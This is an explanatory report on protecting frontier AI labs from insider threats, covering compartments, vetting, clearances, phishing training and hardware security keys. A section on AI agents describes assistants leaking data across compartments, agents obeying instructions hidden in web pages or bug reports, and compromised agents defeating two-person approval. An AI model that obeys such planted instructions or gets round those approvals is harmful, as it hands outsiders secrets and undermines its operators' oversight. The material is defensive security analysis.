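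Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the rising levels of protection with an invented researcher who chooses training data. She wants to know how the efficiency of another team's secret training recipe depends on the data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the other team's leader sends her only a summary of what she needs. At level 3, a member of the recipe's compartment prepares the summary and sends it through a monitored channel, which raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything before.

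At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she does not know who works on the recipe. Two researchers write the summary inside a secure building, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it to her compartment on a controlled storage device under a two-person rule.

| Level for insights | How the lab divides information | Main restrictions on staff |
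|---|---|---|
| 2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it, and access depends on role | Encrypted and centrally managed devices, security training, formal exit procedures |
| 3 | Compartments with codewords, access lists and monitored transfers | No personal devices or USB drives for AI research, limits on copying and screenshots, spot checks, screening of new hires |
| 4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two people needed for the most sensitive insights | Prior approval for foreign travel, disclosure of relationships that could create conflicts or coercion, searches on leaving secure areas, remote work only from approved fixed sites |
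| 5 | One top compartment per person, in physically separate buildings | Government clearance or an equivalent check, no remote work on insights, travel restrictions, possibly living on site |

Each level includes the measures below it. Level 2 costs little, and its exit procedures and central control of devices are common practice in industry. Staff begin to notice the constraints at level 3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 4 and 5 to change how a company operates and think some measures may need government help. A lab that expects to need secure buildings and a supply of cleared staff has to start early, because both can take years to prepare. The level 5 clearance rule also rules out routine sharing with foreign nationals, which could exclude some of the people who invented the protected methods.

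Compartments fail when the organisation works around them. A manager who oversees six teams needs to know something about all six, and researchers who are stuck will ask a friend at lunch. Summaries can also reveal more together than their authors intended. Ten individually harmless answers about how a recipe behaves with different data might let a good researcher reconstruct the recipe. The owner of a compartment therefore has to track what has already been shared and with whom.

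### AI agents that use an employee's access

An AI assistant connected to the company's code, documents and messages can pass information between compartments without anyone deciding to share it. A researcher might ask why training became cheaper last month and get an answer drawn from another team's private notes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify coding assistants and research automation as possible sources of such leaks, and report that security staff at frontier labs are increasingly worried about them. If an assistant can read all ten compartments and will answer anyone in them, the example lab's chance of losing everything returns to 39 per cent.

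According to a court filing reported by AsiaOne, the former OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder used a staff AI tool to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. He also used it to find out which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers, the filing alleges. Few engineers need this information, so if the allegation is correct, the tool gave him too much access.

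An assistant should search only the documents that the user has permission to open, and should recheck that permission for each request. It also needs a separate memory for each compartment, or one user's secrets could turn up in another user's answer. A model trained on secret notes may also repeat them to anyone who uses it. At level 2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would therefore restrict the use of sensitive insights as training data. At level 4, they would also ban coding assistants that send data to outside companies. A frontier lab could comply with that ban more easily than most firms, since it can run its own model inside the compartment.

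An agent should get less access than the employee using it. With the same permissions, it can do whatever the employee can do, much faster. Ding spent months copying notes from files that an agent could collect in an afternoon. An agent may also follow instructions hidden in something it reads, such as a web page or a bug report, so an outsider could direct it without stealing anyone's password. It should have access only to the files for its current task, with a cap on how much it can read and credentials that expire when the task ends. It should also need a person's approval to send data outside.

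Agents also weaken two-person approval. Suppose each of the 50 access holders runs an agent with their permissions, and each agent has its own 0.1 per cent chance of compromise. If one person or agent could act alone, the yearly risk would rise from 4.9 to 9.5 per cent. Under a two-person rule, the bigger problem is that the agents are not independent, because they probably run on the same model. A hidden instruction that compromises the requester's agent may well compromise the approver's too. The approval therefore has to come from a person who reads the request and touches a physical key, and the agent must not be able to take over the session afterwards.

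Monitoring of agents is still incomplete. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document, highlights the company's admission that after-the-fact monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that monitoring has expanded to cover most internal use of frontier agents. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

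### What labs say they do

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* reports more than 100 security controls for the company's weights. Besides requiring two-person approval and limiting data, Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on company devices and gives changes to important code extra review. In May 2025, 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks. The same proportion at the example lab would be 260 people.

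The standard behind these controls did not cover the insiders who matter most, those who had access to systems that process weights or could request it. At the example lab, it would have been designed to stop the other 4,950 employees but not these 50. It also excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. Two-person approval still makes theft harder for the 50 insiders, and Anthropic said it would strengthen its protection against them. Anthropic also said it still had to reduce the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

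OpenAI limits each project to staff with specific clearance, a practice that The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* calls "information tenting". While the company was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, staff could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI also keeps internal systems offline unless someone has approved a connection. In a statement on its security, OpenAI promised continuous oversight of everyone with access to its systems and models. AsiaOne, citing one person familiar with the change, reports that a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

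Labs also separate staff physically. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes "tented spaces" and turnstiles at OpenAI's offices, with different access rules for private and public meeting rooms. Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit. Anthropic says it currently combines strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk.

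Closed buildings protect conversations and whiteboards, which file permissions can't cover, but do little to stop someone who works inside or to protect a shared repository that staff can open from another floor. Besides requesting a list of controls, anyone judging a lab's protection should ask how many people can open the weights today, how many accounts can change the approval rule, how many exceptions are in force, and how old the oldest exception is.

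### The argument over productivity and buildings

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted agreed on compartments in principle but disagreed strongly about measures that slow research. Most on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that tight security would be expensive. They differed on whether protecting a particular company's insights was worth the disruption.

Speed matters to labs because insights are valuable for a limited time. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that competition was so intense that AI leaders could not sacrifice speed for security, even against the country's greatest adversaries. Some OpenAI staff who had raised concerns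 with management got a similar impression. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security.

If each of the example lab's 500 researchers asks someone in another compartment for information twice a week, and each request takes half an hour of staff time, the requests will take 24,000 hours over 48 weeks, or the work of about 12 full-time employees. The delays probably harm research more than the lost hours do, because a researcher who needs an answer today may get it days later or give up on the idea.

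Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely a compromise is. Suppose the lab's insights put it a year ahead of a rival, and a compromised researcher gives the rival everything they can see. Without compartments, the expected loss is 39 per cent of that year, or about 20 weeks. With ten equal compartments, it is about two and a half weeks. Compartments therefore save the lab roughly 18 weeks, so they are worth a 10 per cent slowdown, which loses it about five. But if *p* is 0.01 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, they save only a little over two weeks, and the same slowdown is no longer worth it. This calculation covers only the lab's commercial lead. If an insight could help someone build a weapon, the public would have reason to want the lab to be slower and safer than its shareholders would.

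Some experts in traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded buildings were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential against states. The recorder at OpenAI supports the intelligence experts' concern that conversations could be overheard, but it is weaker support for shielded buildings, since staff found the device within two days by much simpler means. Most labs could sensibly start with separate meeting rooms and regular inspections, and leave shielding until they are trying to stop the most capable states.

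### Keeping research open to scrutiny

Tight limits on access can also hide mistakes and misconduct. Safety researchers may be unable to judge what could go wrong with a model unless they know how it was trained, and staff cannot object to a risky project they have never heard of. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from level 2 upwards, but this does not help if access limits keep staff from seeing the problem.

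In October 2026, OpenAI cut ties with two safety researchers and a programme manager who had allegedly given sensitive details to an outside group that tests AI models. According to *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026), some of the details concerned how OpenAI's systems are built. OpenAI said the three had bypassed company procedures and broken its trust. The company had also said it would let outside groups test its top models for safety risks sooner. A rival would want such details, but testers may need some of them too. It isn't clear from the public account whether the three could have passed on the same information through an approved route. A lab that wants outside testing should provide such a route, with a named person who has to answer requests within days, because staff will otherwise be tempted to share information without approval.

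Anthropic lets staff read some details that it withholds from the public. It made the redacted parts of its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 available to its technical employees and an internal team that challenges the company's reasoning, and asked reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. All full-time employees receive the unredacted *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, although the public version is redacted partly to avoid telling attackers about current protections. At a lab with 5,000 staff and a *p* of 0.1 per cent, an attacker would almost certainly be able to get a document shared this widely. That risk may be worth taking so that staff can criticise a plan, but it would be far too high for a training recipe.

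People outside the research teams can provide some of the scrutiny. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. For secrets that few employees may see, a lab could also appoint safety reviewers with access to every compartment. At the example lab, ten such reviewers would create a 1 per cent chance each year that an attacker gets everything through one of them, compared with 39 per cent if all 500 researchers could see everything. The reviewers should be able to read the research and run tests on the models, but they do not need permission to copy the weights.

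## Checking people before they get access

Before giving an applicant access, a lab has to decide whether they are who they claim to be and whether they can be trusted. The lab can usually confirm their identity within days. Trustworthiness is much harder to judge, because most people who betray an employer seem to decide to do so after they are hired.

### False applicants

The largest known group of false applicants works for North Korea. Its government sends skilled IT workers abroad to get remote jobs under false names and takes most of their wages. The US Treasury put the schemes' income at nearly $800 million in 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*.

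Amazon has flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs there (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*). The total roughly doubled in a year, and an Amazon security executive said applicants use AI to make false work histories harder to spot. The total includes only the attempts Amazon noticed, so better detection may explain some of the increase.

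Okta, an identity software company, studied the same activity and linked about 130 false identities to more than 6,500 first interviews at over 5,000 companies, or roughly 50 interviews per identity (Conant and Tilley, 2025, *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*). At most 10 per cent of the candidates reached a follow-up interview. Interviews at AI companies had risen markedly since mid-2023, but Conant and Tilley thought the applicants were following the growth in vacancies rather than singling out AI. Okta has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells identity checks, and outsiders cannot confirm its count because it withheld some of its methods.

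The start-up Endorsed gave a higher estimate, finding North Korean fraud patterns in half of remote IT applications, according to *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns* (Gerut, 2026). A pattern is weaker evidence than a confirmed impostor, and one operator can send hundreds of applications, so a small number of people could have sent that half.

In April 2026, the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* announced prison terms of 108 and 92 months for two New Jersey men who helped North Korean workers. Their network used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get the workers jobs at more than 100 US companies. Helpers kept hundreds of company computers at their homes and attached devices that let the workers control them from overseas, an arrangement known as a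 laptop farm.

One victim was a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Over about ten weeks in early 2024, someone overseas used a company laptop to access files that included export-controlled technical data. Fake workers may usually be after wages, but one in the right job can also steal secrets.

Constantin reported that Anthropic told investors in its 2026 share-sale filing that it had been targeted by "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. Anthropic also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could put pressure on staff after they join. Companies list many possible dangers in such filings, but Anthropic described the false applicants as a threat it had already faced. This does not show that it hired one.

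### Checks on identity

Guidance from the FBI (2025) advises employers to contact an applicant's past employers and universities directly, and to require fingerprinting or a drug test in person where possible. Employers should send equipment only to the address on the new employee's identity documents, and ask for more proof if the person wants it sent elsewhere. They should give the person no access to any system until the background check is complete. Earlier FBI guidance recommends checking remote workers through E-Verify, a US government service that compares a new employee's details with official records.

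| Check | What it can expose | How an impostor might still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing documents, photographs and contact details | Forged or reused identities | Using a real person's stolen identity consistently |
| E-Verify | Details that do not match official records | Using stolen details that do match |
| Calling employers and universities | Invented jobs and degrees | Borrowing a real person's history |
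| Live video without a blurred background | Altered video, or a different person from last time | Paying a stand-in, or using better video software |
| Fingerprinting or a document check in person | Someone who is not where or who they claim to be | Sending a stand-in |
| Handing over the laptop in person | Delivery to a laptop farm | Posting the laptop to someone else afterwards |

Meeting the applicant in person is the strongest of these checks because it forces someone to travel and risk arrest. But the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly with allied governments, warns that the workers increasingly pay other people to attend interviews and even to meet employers face to face. The lab therefore has to confirm that the person it met is the one doing the work. It can photograph the candidate at the interview and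 compare the photograph with the person who collects the laptop and whoever appears in later meetings.

Some video checks are becoming less useful. In 2025, the FBI suggested asking candidates to wave a hand in front of their face, which may disrupt AI-generated video. The test will probably work less well as the software improves, and a real person standing in for the candidate can pass it easily.

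Contractors need the same checks, but a lab that hires them through another company may never see their documents. Conant and Tilley found that outsourcing firms were often among the companies that interviewed false workers. The lab can require these checks in its contracts, but it should still meet anyone who will handle sensitive systems.

In-person checks remain manageable as attempts increase because only people who receive an offer need them. If the example lab hires 1,000 people a year and spends an hour checking each one, the checks take 1,000 hours a year, or half of one employee's working time. Ten times as many false applications would give recruiters more work but would not require more in-person checks unless more impostors received offers.

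Employees hired before the lab introduced these checks can go through them when they next ask for sensitive access. None of the checks will stop a planted insider who applies under their own name with a genuine degree.

### How the US government decides on a clearance

A security clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information, which the government has formally restricted for national security. The main levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Some intelligence requires a further approval, usually called SCI access.

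An agency or an approved contractor first has to show that the person's job requires classified information. The applicant then fills in the SF-86, the form that hackers stole from the Office of Personnel Management. The form also covers past jobs, travel, drug use, crimes and mental health. Investigators, most of whom work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, compare the answers with police, court, credit and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them.

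A different official, an adjudicator, judges the results against 13 guidelines. These include allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, finances, alcohol and drugs, criminal conduct, and honesty during the process. A problem in one area does not automatically disqualify an applicant. The adjudicator considers how serious and recent it was, whether the applicant admitted it, and what has changed since. For example, an applicant who hid a debt may be refused even though someone with larger debts from a medical emergency and a repayment plan might pass. An applicant who is refused can see the reasons and appeal.

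The government can search records and question people on a scale that no private employer can match, but the process is slow. Top Secret decisions have often taken more than half a year. The wait varies with the backlog, so a lab with cleared work should plan around the agency's latest quarterly figures. Some agencies add a polygraph, which makes the wait longer.

### What vetting can predict

In Herbig's study of Americans who spied, 37 of the 67 who began after 1990 had passed vetting and held a security clearance when they started. That is a small number among the millions of people who held clearances over those 25 years. But this doesn't prove that vetting kept the number low, because nobody knows how many of the people who were denied a clearance would have spied.

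A check before hiring cannot find problems that develop later. Just over half of the recent group were 40 or older when they began, often long after the government had first examined them. Benjamin Bishop, a retired army officer working as a defence contractor in Hawaii, was 59 and held a Top Secret clearance with SCI access when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference in 2011. They began a relationship, and he later gave her classified information. He was required to report foreign contacts, but he disguised her identity on the form by using a male version of her name.

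AI researchers are mostly younger than Herbig's group, and many have short work histories, which leaves even less for an investigator to examine.

Motives are also hard to find in records. Money was a motive for 28 per cent of the recent group, and 68 per cent received no payment. A credit check may reveal that someone is under financial pressure, but it would do little to identify the 22 per cent who had divided loyalties or the 16 per cent who were partly trying to please a relative, friend or handler.

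Another 29 of the 67 had no clearance when they began. Across Herbig's whole sample since 1947, people without clearances most often relied on an accomplice with access to classified information, and ten used what they remembered of secrets they had once been allowed to see. At a lab, the equivalents would be an employee's spouse and a former researcher, and the lab's vetting for sensitive roles would cover neither.

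Some spies do join an organization intending to harm it. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez while she was a graduate student in Washington, and in 1984 she recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. Both trained secretly in Cuba in 1985, and Montes became the top Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the US military's intelligence service. She reported to Cuba for 17 years. Cuban intelligence also told Walter Kendall Myers to seek a job with access to secrets. He joined the State Department, where he obtained a Top Secret clearance and spied with his wife's help until he retired.

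Planted insiders like these appear to be a minority. A 2013 CPNI study of insider cases in British organisations found that deliberate infiltration was rare and that most of the insiders decided to misuse their access after they were hired.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten hostile insiders joins with bad intentions and the rest turn hostile later. Vetting that catches 80 per cent of the first group would stop only 8 per cent of all hostile insiders. But a planted insider backed by a foreign state may do more damage than a disgruntled employee. If each planted insider does ten times as much harm as any other, the same vetting would prevent about 42 per cent of the harm. Vetting before hiring is therefore most useful to a lab that expects states to target it, and even that lab needs to keep checking people after they join.

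### Why good tests fail when spies are rare

A base rate is the share of a group that has the trait a test looks for. When it is very low, even a fairly accurate test flags far more innocent people than guilty ones.

The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded in its 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* that polygraphs were not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening staff. A polygraph records breathing, heart activity and sweating while a person answers questions, and an examiner looks for reactions that might indicate deception. The council imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of whom were spies. A test that caught eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees, so about 199 out of every 200 people who failed would be innocent. The council thought real screening was probably less accurate than this.

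Suppose that five of the example lab's 5,000 staff are hostile, and that a test detects 80 per cent of hostile insiders and wrongly flags 16 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 0.8 × 5 = 4 hostile insiders, miss the fifth, and flag 0.16 × 4,995 ≈ 799 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is hostile is 4 ÷ 803, or about 0.5 per cent. If each flag took 20 hours to investigate, the lab would need about eight people working full time for a year to investigate them all.

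Making the test harder to fail reduces false alarms but lets more hostile insiders through. If the scores of innocent people and hostile insiders follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags only about 18 innocent people would catch just one of the five hostile insiders. For the test to keep its 80 per cent detection rate and for half the people it flags to be hostile, it could produce only four false alarms among the 4,995 innocent people, a rate 200 times lower than 16 per cent.

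Combining tests helps if they make different mistakes. If the 803 people flagged by the first test took a second, independent test of the same quality, it would flag about three hostile insiders and 128 innocent people. But someone who is nervous in one interview will probably be nervous in the next, so the real improvement would be smaller.

The same test is much more useful against false applicants, because they are far more common. The table keeps the detection rate at 80 per cent and the false alarm rate at 16 per cent, and changes only the base rate.

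| Group tested | Hostile or false | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 staff at the example lab | 5 | 4 | 799 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 remote finalists, if one in 20 is false | 50 | 40 | 152 | 21% |
| 1,000 remote applications, if half are false | 500 | 400 | 80 | 83% |

The lab can also easily correct its mistakes about applicants by asking a flagged finalist to come to an office with a passport, which settles most cases in an hour. A loyal employee has no comparable way to prove that they will stay loyal.

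People who defend polygraphs argue that the prospect of a test deters some spies and leads others to confess. A test can also give investigators a reason to look more closely. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who was selling secrets to Russia, did not pass a routine polygraph in October 1995. Investigators then examined his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him in November 1996. But Velazquez and Montes practised polygraph tests during training in Cuba, and Aldrich Ames passed two while spying for Moscow. Colleagues may also stop questioning the behaviour of someone who has passed.

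The same arithmetic applies to any test of loyalty, including personality questionnaires and AI systems that score employees' messages or social media posts. A vendor that claims to catch 80 per cent of insiders should also have to say how many innocent people it flags and explain how it measured both figures when so few confirmed insiders exist.

### The dispute over foreign-born staff

Some security officials want labs to restrict foreign nationals, or at least those from countries that spy on AI companies. A government can pressure an employee by threatening relatives, refusing to renew a passport or appealing to patriotism. Chinese law requires citizens to support state intelligence work, which makes it harder for someone with family in China to resist that pressure.

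Herbig found that coercion has become rare among American spies, with seven cases among those who began before 1980 and two in each later period. Herbig attributes the decline partly to the fall of the Iron Curtain, because the Soviet bloc could no longer threaten relatives trapped in Eastern Europe. Some AI researchers have relatives in countries whose governments can still threaten them, so the decline is less reassuring for AI labs than it seems.

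Counts of spies differ depending on whom they include. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, identified 1,485 people who spied on US soil between 1990 and 2019, against the government or private organisations. Of these, 890 were born abroad and 583 in the United States. By contrast, Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, reported that 65 per cent of the spies in a 2008 study by Herbig were native-born. Herbig's studies cover only American citizens, mostly people who spied on the government. They leave out foreign nationals who stole company secrets, so the Cato figures are more relevant to an AI lab.

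By that count, about 60 per cent of identified spies were foreign-born, although immigrants made up less than 15 per cent of the population throughout the period. The gap may partly reflect where investigators chose to look. But 890 people over 30 years is about 30 a year, or roughly one in a million immigrants each year.

Nationality is therefore a poor test for hostile insiders, even if foreign-born staff pose a higher risk. Suppose that half of the example lab's staff were born abroad, including four of its five hostile insiders. Treating every foreign-born employee as a suspect would flag those four along with 2,496 innocent people. The imagined test with a 16 per cent false alarm rate also caught four, with less than a third as many false alarms.

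A lab that excluded foreign-born people would lose many of its researchers, since a large share of the AI researchers working in the United States grew up abroad, many of them in China. Researchers who left could take their knowledge to a competitor in another country, and those who stayed might be less willing to report a threat against their family because they would expect the company to use the report against them.

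The exclusion would also miss people like Montes and Myers. Myers was a great-grandson of Alexander Graham Bell, attended exclusive private schools and took no money from Cuba. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow for years, was born in Chicago.

The US Justice Department's China Initiative showed how suspicion of a whole group can go wrong. From 2018 to 2022, the programme prioritised cases of Chinese espionage and theft of trade secrets. It contributed to some serious convictions, including that of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had targeted aviation companies. But many cases against academics concerned undisclosed links with Chinese institutions and did not allege that anyone had stolen secrets. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT in early 2022. A month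 later, the department ended the programme. The official responsible said it had created a harmful perception of bias, although he had not found that prejudice drove the prosecutions.

Pressure on relatives is a real danger, mainly for people with family in certain countries, but very few of those people will ever do harm. A lab can ask everyone with access to weights the same questions about close relatives, financial interests and obligations abroad. Herbig found that notable shares of native-born American spies also had foreign relatives or other foreign ties, so asking only about birthplace would miss some people with such ties. The lab should use the answers mainly to plan help, such as a private contact to call if someone threatens a parent.

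A lab has the strongest case for treating people differently when it has specific information, for example that a state has recently threatened several employees' families. Even then, it could offer those employees extra support and require all staff to involve a second person in the most sensitive actions, without removing anyone because of where they were born.

### What a private lab can do

A private company cannot get government clearances for its staff just to protect its own secrets. A US agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor the company for classified work, the company needs its own approval, and each employee must need classified information for their job. With rare exceptions, only US citizens qualify. A lab with a classified contract can get clearances for the staff who work on it, but not for its other researchers. The government also does not normally give the employer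 its investigation file, so the lab learns little beyond the result.

A lab that required security clearances for jobs with no classified work would in effect limit those jobs to citizens. US immigration law generally forbids employers from preferring citizens over permanent residents, refugees and other protected workers, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. Civil rights law separately bans discrimination based on national origin. A lab that asks only applicants with foreign accents for extra identity documents could break the law even if it hires them.

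Export controls are an exception because they can require a licence before a company shares certain technical information with particular foreign nationals, even inside the United States. John Reece Roth, a physics professor at the University of Tennessee, let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work on export-controlled drone research for the Air Force after being warned that this was illegal. He was sentenced to four years in prison. A lab should therefore check whether a project is controlled before deciding who can join, and restrict only that project, rather than turning away foreign applicants for every job.

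Federal law also stops most private employers from requiring polygraph tests. A narrow exception lets them ask an employee to take one while investigating a specific loss, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that person. Testing everyone would be of little use to a lab anyway, because so few employees are spies that most of those who failed would be innocent.

Private employers can do much of the ordinary checking that goes into a security clearance. With the applicant's written permission, a lab can buy a background report covering court records, past jobs and education. It has to show the applicant the report before rejecting them because of it, which gives them a chance to correct mistakes, such as records that belong to someone with a similar name. State laws add limits. In California, most employers can ask about criminal history only after making a conditional offer, and can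 use credit reports only for certain jobs, including some with access to trade secrets. Anthropic's privacy notice for US applicants lists passports, visas and driving licences among the documents it collects to verify identity.

The example lab could check every new employee's identity in person and confirm their jobs and degrees directly. For the 450 people who see sensitive research but cannot reach weights, it could also get a background report and require a declaration of outside work and financial interests. For the 50 who can reach weights, it could add a long interview, talk to former colleagues they did not name as references, and have a second reviewer examine the decision. At five hours for each of the 450 and 40 hours for each of the 50, the extra work would take 4,250 hours, about a year's work for two employees.

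The interviews with the 50 people would rarely find a spy. If hostile insiders are as common in this group as among the staff as a whole, the expected number of them in the group is 0.05. The interviews are more likely to uncover a debt, an undeclared job offer or a threat to a relative, which the lab can often help with before anyone exploits it. If an interview raises a concern, the lab should tell the person what it is and let them answer. It can delay their access to the weights while they work on something else.

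## Making impersonation and phishing fail

An employee who has passed every background check can still type a password into a fake login page or follow orders from a caller using a cloned voice. A lab can train its staff to recognise these tricks, and it can also set up its systems so that even an employee who is completely fooled cannot give the attacker what they want. Nearly every large company relies on such training, but the evidence that it works is weak.

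### What training trials have found

Security teams usually train staff with simulated phishing. They send harmless imitation phishing emails, and anyone who clicks sees a page explaining which warning signs they missed. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of these exercises at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian medical centre. The centre randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups. After a click, four groups saw different versions of a training page, while the control group saw only an error message.

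Trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more, with 1.8 per cent of recipients clicking on a fake Outlook password reset and 30.8 per cent on a fake change to the holiday policy. By the eighth month, 56 per cent of all staff had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails. Having recently taken the annual security course made no detectable difference.

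Many employees closed the training page without reading it. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who finished an interactive version were 19 per cent less likely to fail later tests than those who did not, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

In an earlier trial, training seemed to backfire. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails. A random half saw a training page whenever they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half, and took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155. Employees did not have to read the page, and it may have given them false confidence. In a later questionnaire, completed by only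 151 people, 43 per cent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe.

In the same trial, warnings worked much better than training. When the email program displayed a warning above the message, staff clicked on about 3.5 per cent of the simulated emails, compared with 10.1 per cent without one. Listing the reasons for suspicion added little. A warning can appear only if a filter detects something suspicious. The company put these warnings only on its own test emails, so some staff may have learned that a warning meant a test.

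*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) divided 12,511 staff of a US financial technology company into three groups, which received a lecture course, the same course with interactive exercises, or no training. Neither course detectably changed how often people clicked on phishing emails or reported them. Harder emails raised the click rate from 7 to 15 per cent. The untrained group had only 462 people, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego.

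All three trials used standard templates, not messages tailored to each recipient by AI. Two 2026 studies used AI-written messages, but neither tested training. *Engineered Persuasion* found that more personal detail made the emails more convincing, raised people's stated intention to click and lowered reporting. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, participants with moderate knowledge of phishing were less suspicious of emails that were more personal or seemed to come from a more credible sender.

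*Engineered Persuasion* also points to a weakness in AI-written messages. They can include plausible personal facts but still use a channel or form of request that is unusual in the target's workplace. If a lab has fixed habits, such as never sending login links by text message, its staff can notice a message that breaks them, however well it is written.

### The case for keeping some training

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, tested mandatory training at 20 European companies with about 1,300 staff. Anyone who failed a simulated phishing test had to finish a short course before going back to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5 per cent in January 2024 to an average of 4.2 per cent in the last quarter.

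No group went without the training, though, and failure rates ranged from zero to 36 per cent across the emails, so a run of easier emails could have produced much of the improvement. Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70 per cent of employees who failed once did not fail again. This need not reflect learning, because the average failure rate was only 5.1 per cent per email. At that rate, an untrained employee would have a 77 per cent chance of getting through five more emails safely.

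The content of the training page may explain some of the disagreement. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns among 19,341 staff of a US university. Of those who clicked on one email, 20 per cent clicked on the next, compared with 9 per cent of those who had not clicked. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people, but clicking and seeing the training page still seemed to raise the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The effect largely disappeared when the page urged staff to report suspicious emails, but each page came with a particular email, so it is hard to be sure that the page made the difference.

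The best reason to involve staff is that one employee who reports a phishing email quickly can protect everyone else. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, about 10 per cent of reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. They estimate that if a campaign reached 100 people, between 8 and 25 would report it. Some 21,000 staff at the company had the reporting button, but software sorted most of the reports, leaving about one and a half emails a day for people to judge.

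Rozema and Davis found that the first report of an email in a training group came before the first click in 36 to 55 per cent of cases. Training did not significantly improve this, so an easy reporting button may matter more than a course. Feedback also helps, as employees in the earlier trial reported more after hearing that they had been right.

Reporting is less effective against small campaigns. The hackers known as TA419 wrote to fewer than ten people. If each of nine recipients has an 8 to 25 per cent chance of reporting, the chance that nobody does is between 8 and 47 per cent. Security staff would also find it harder to search other inboxes for related messages if an AI had worded each one differently.

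Training all 5,000 staff at the example lab for an hour a year takes 5,000 hours, or a year's work for two and a half people. The lab could cut the training to 15 minutes per person, covering how to report suspicious messages, which requests need a second check, and why correct personal details in a message don't prove who sent it. The hours saved would be better spent on login systems and help-desk procedures.

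### How a security key stops a fake login page

A password works for anyone who has it, so many companies also require a six-digit code from a text message or an app. Until it expires, the code also works for anyone who has it. An employee who types both into a fake page gives the attacker everything needed to log in to the real one.

A hardware security key, which plugs into a computer or touches a phone, replaces the code with a calculation that depends on the website's address:

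1. When the employee registers the key with a site, the key creates a pair of linked numbers for that site's address. The private number stays inside the key, and the site stores the public one.
2. At each login, the site sends the browser a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser passes the challenge to the key, along with the address of the page that is actually open.
4. The employee touches the key. If it holds a private number for that address, it uses it to sign the challenge and the address together.
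5. The site uses the public number to check the signature, and confirms that the challenge and address are its own.

Suppose the employee opens a perfect copy of the login page at an address that differs by one hyphen. The attacker can fetch a genuine challenge from the real site and relay it within a second. But the browser gives the key the fake page's address. The key has no private number for that address, so it produces no signature, even if the employee doesn't notice the hyphen. If it did produce one, the real site would reject it because the signature would cover the wrong address.

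A passkey works the same way, but usually keeps the private number on a phone or computer instead of a separate device. Many passkeys also sync to a person's other devices through an account with Apple, Google or a password manager. This makes a lost phone less of a problem, but an attacker who takes over that account may be able to get the passkey. Hardware keys that never release their private numbers are better for staff who can access weights or sensitive research.

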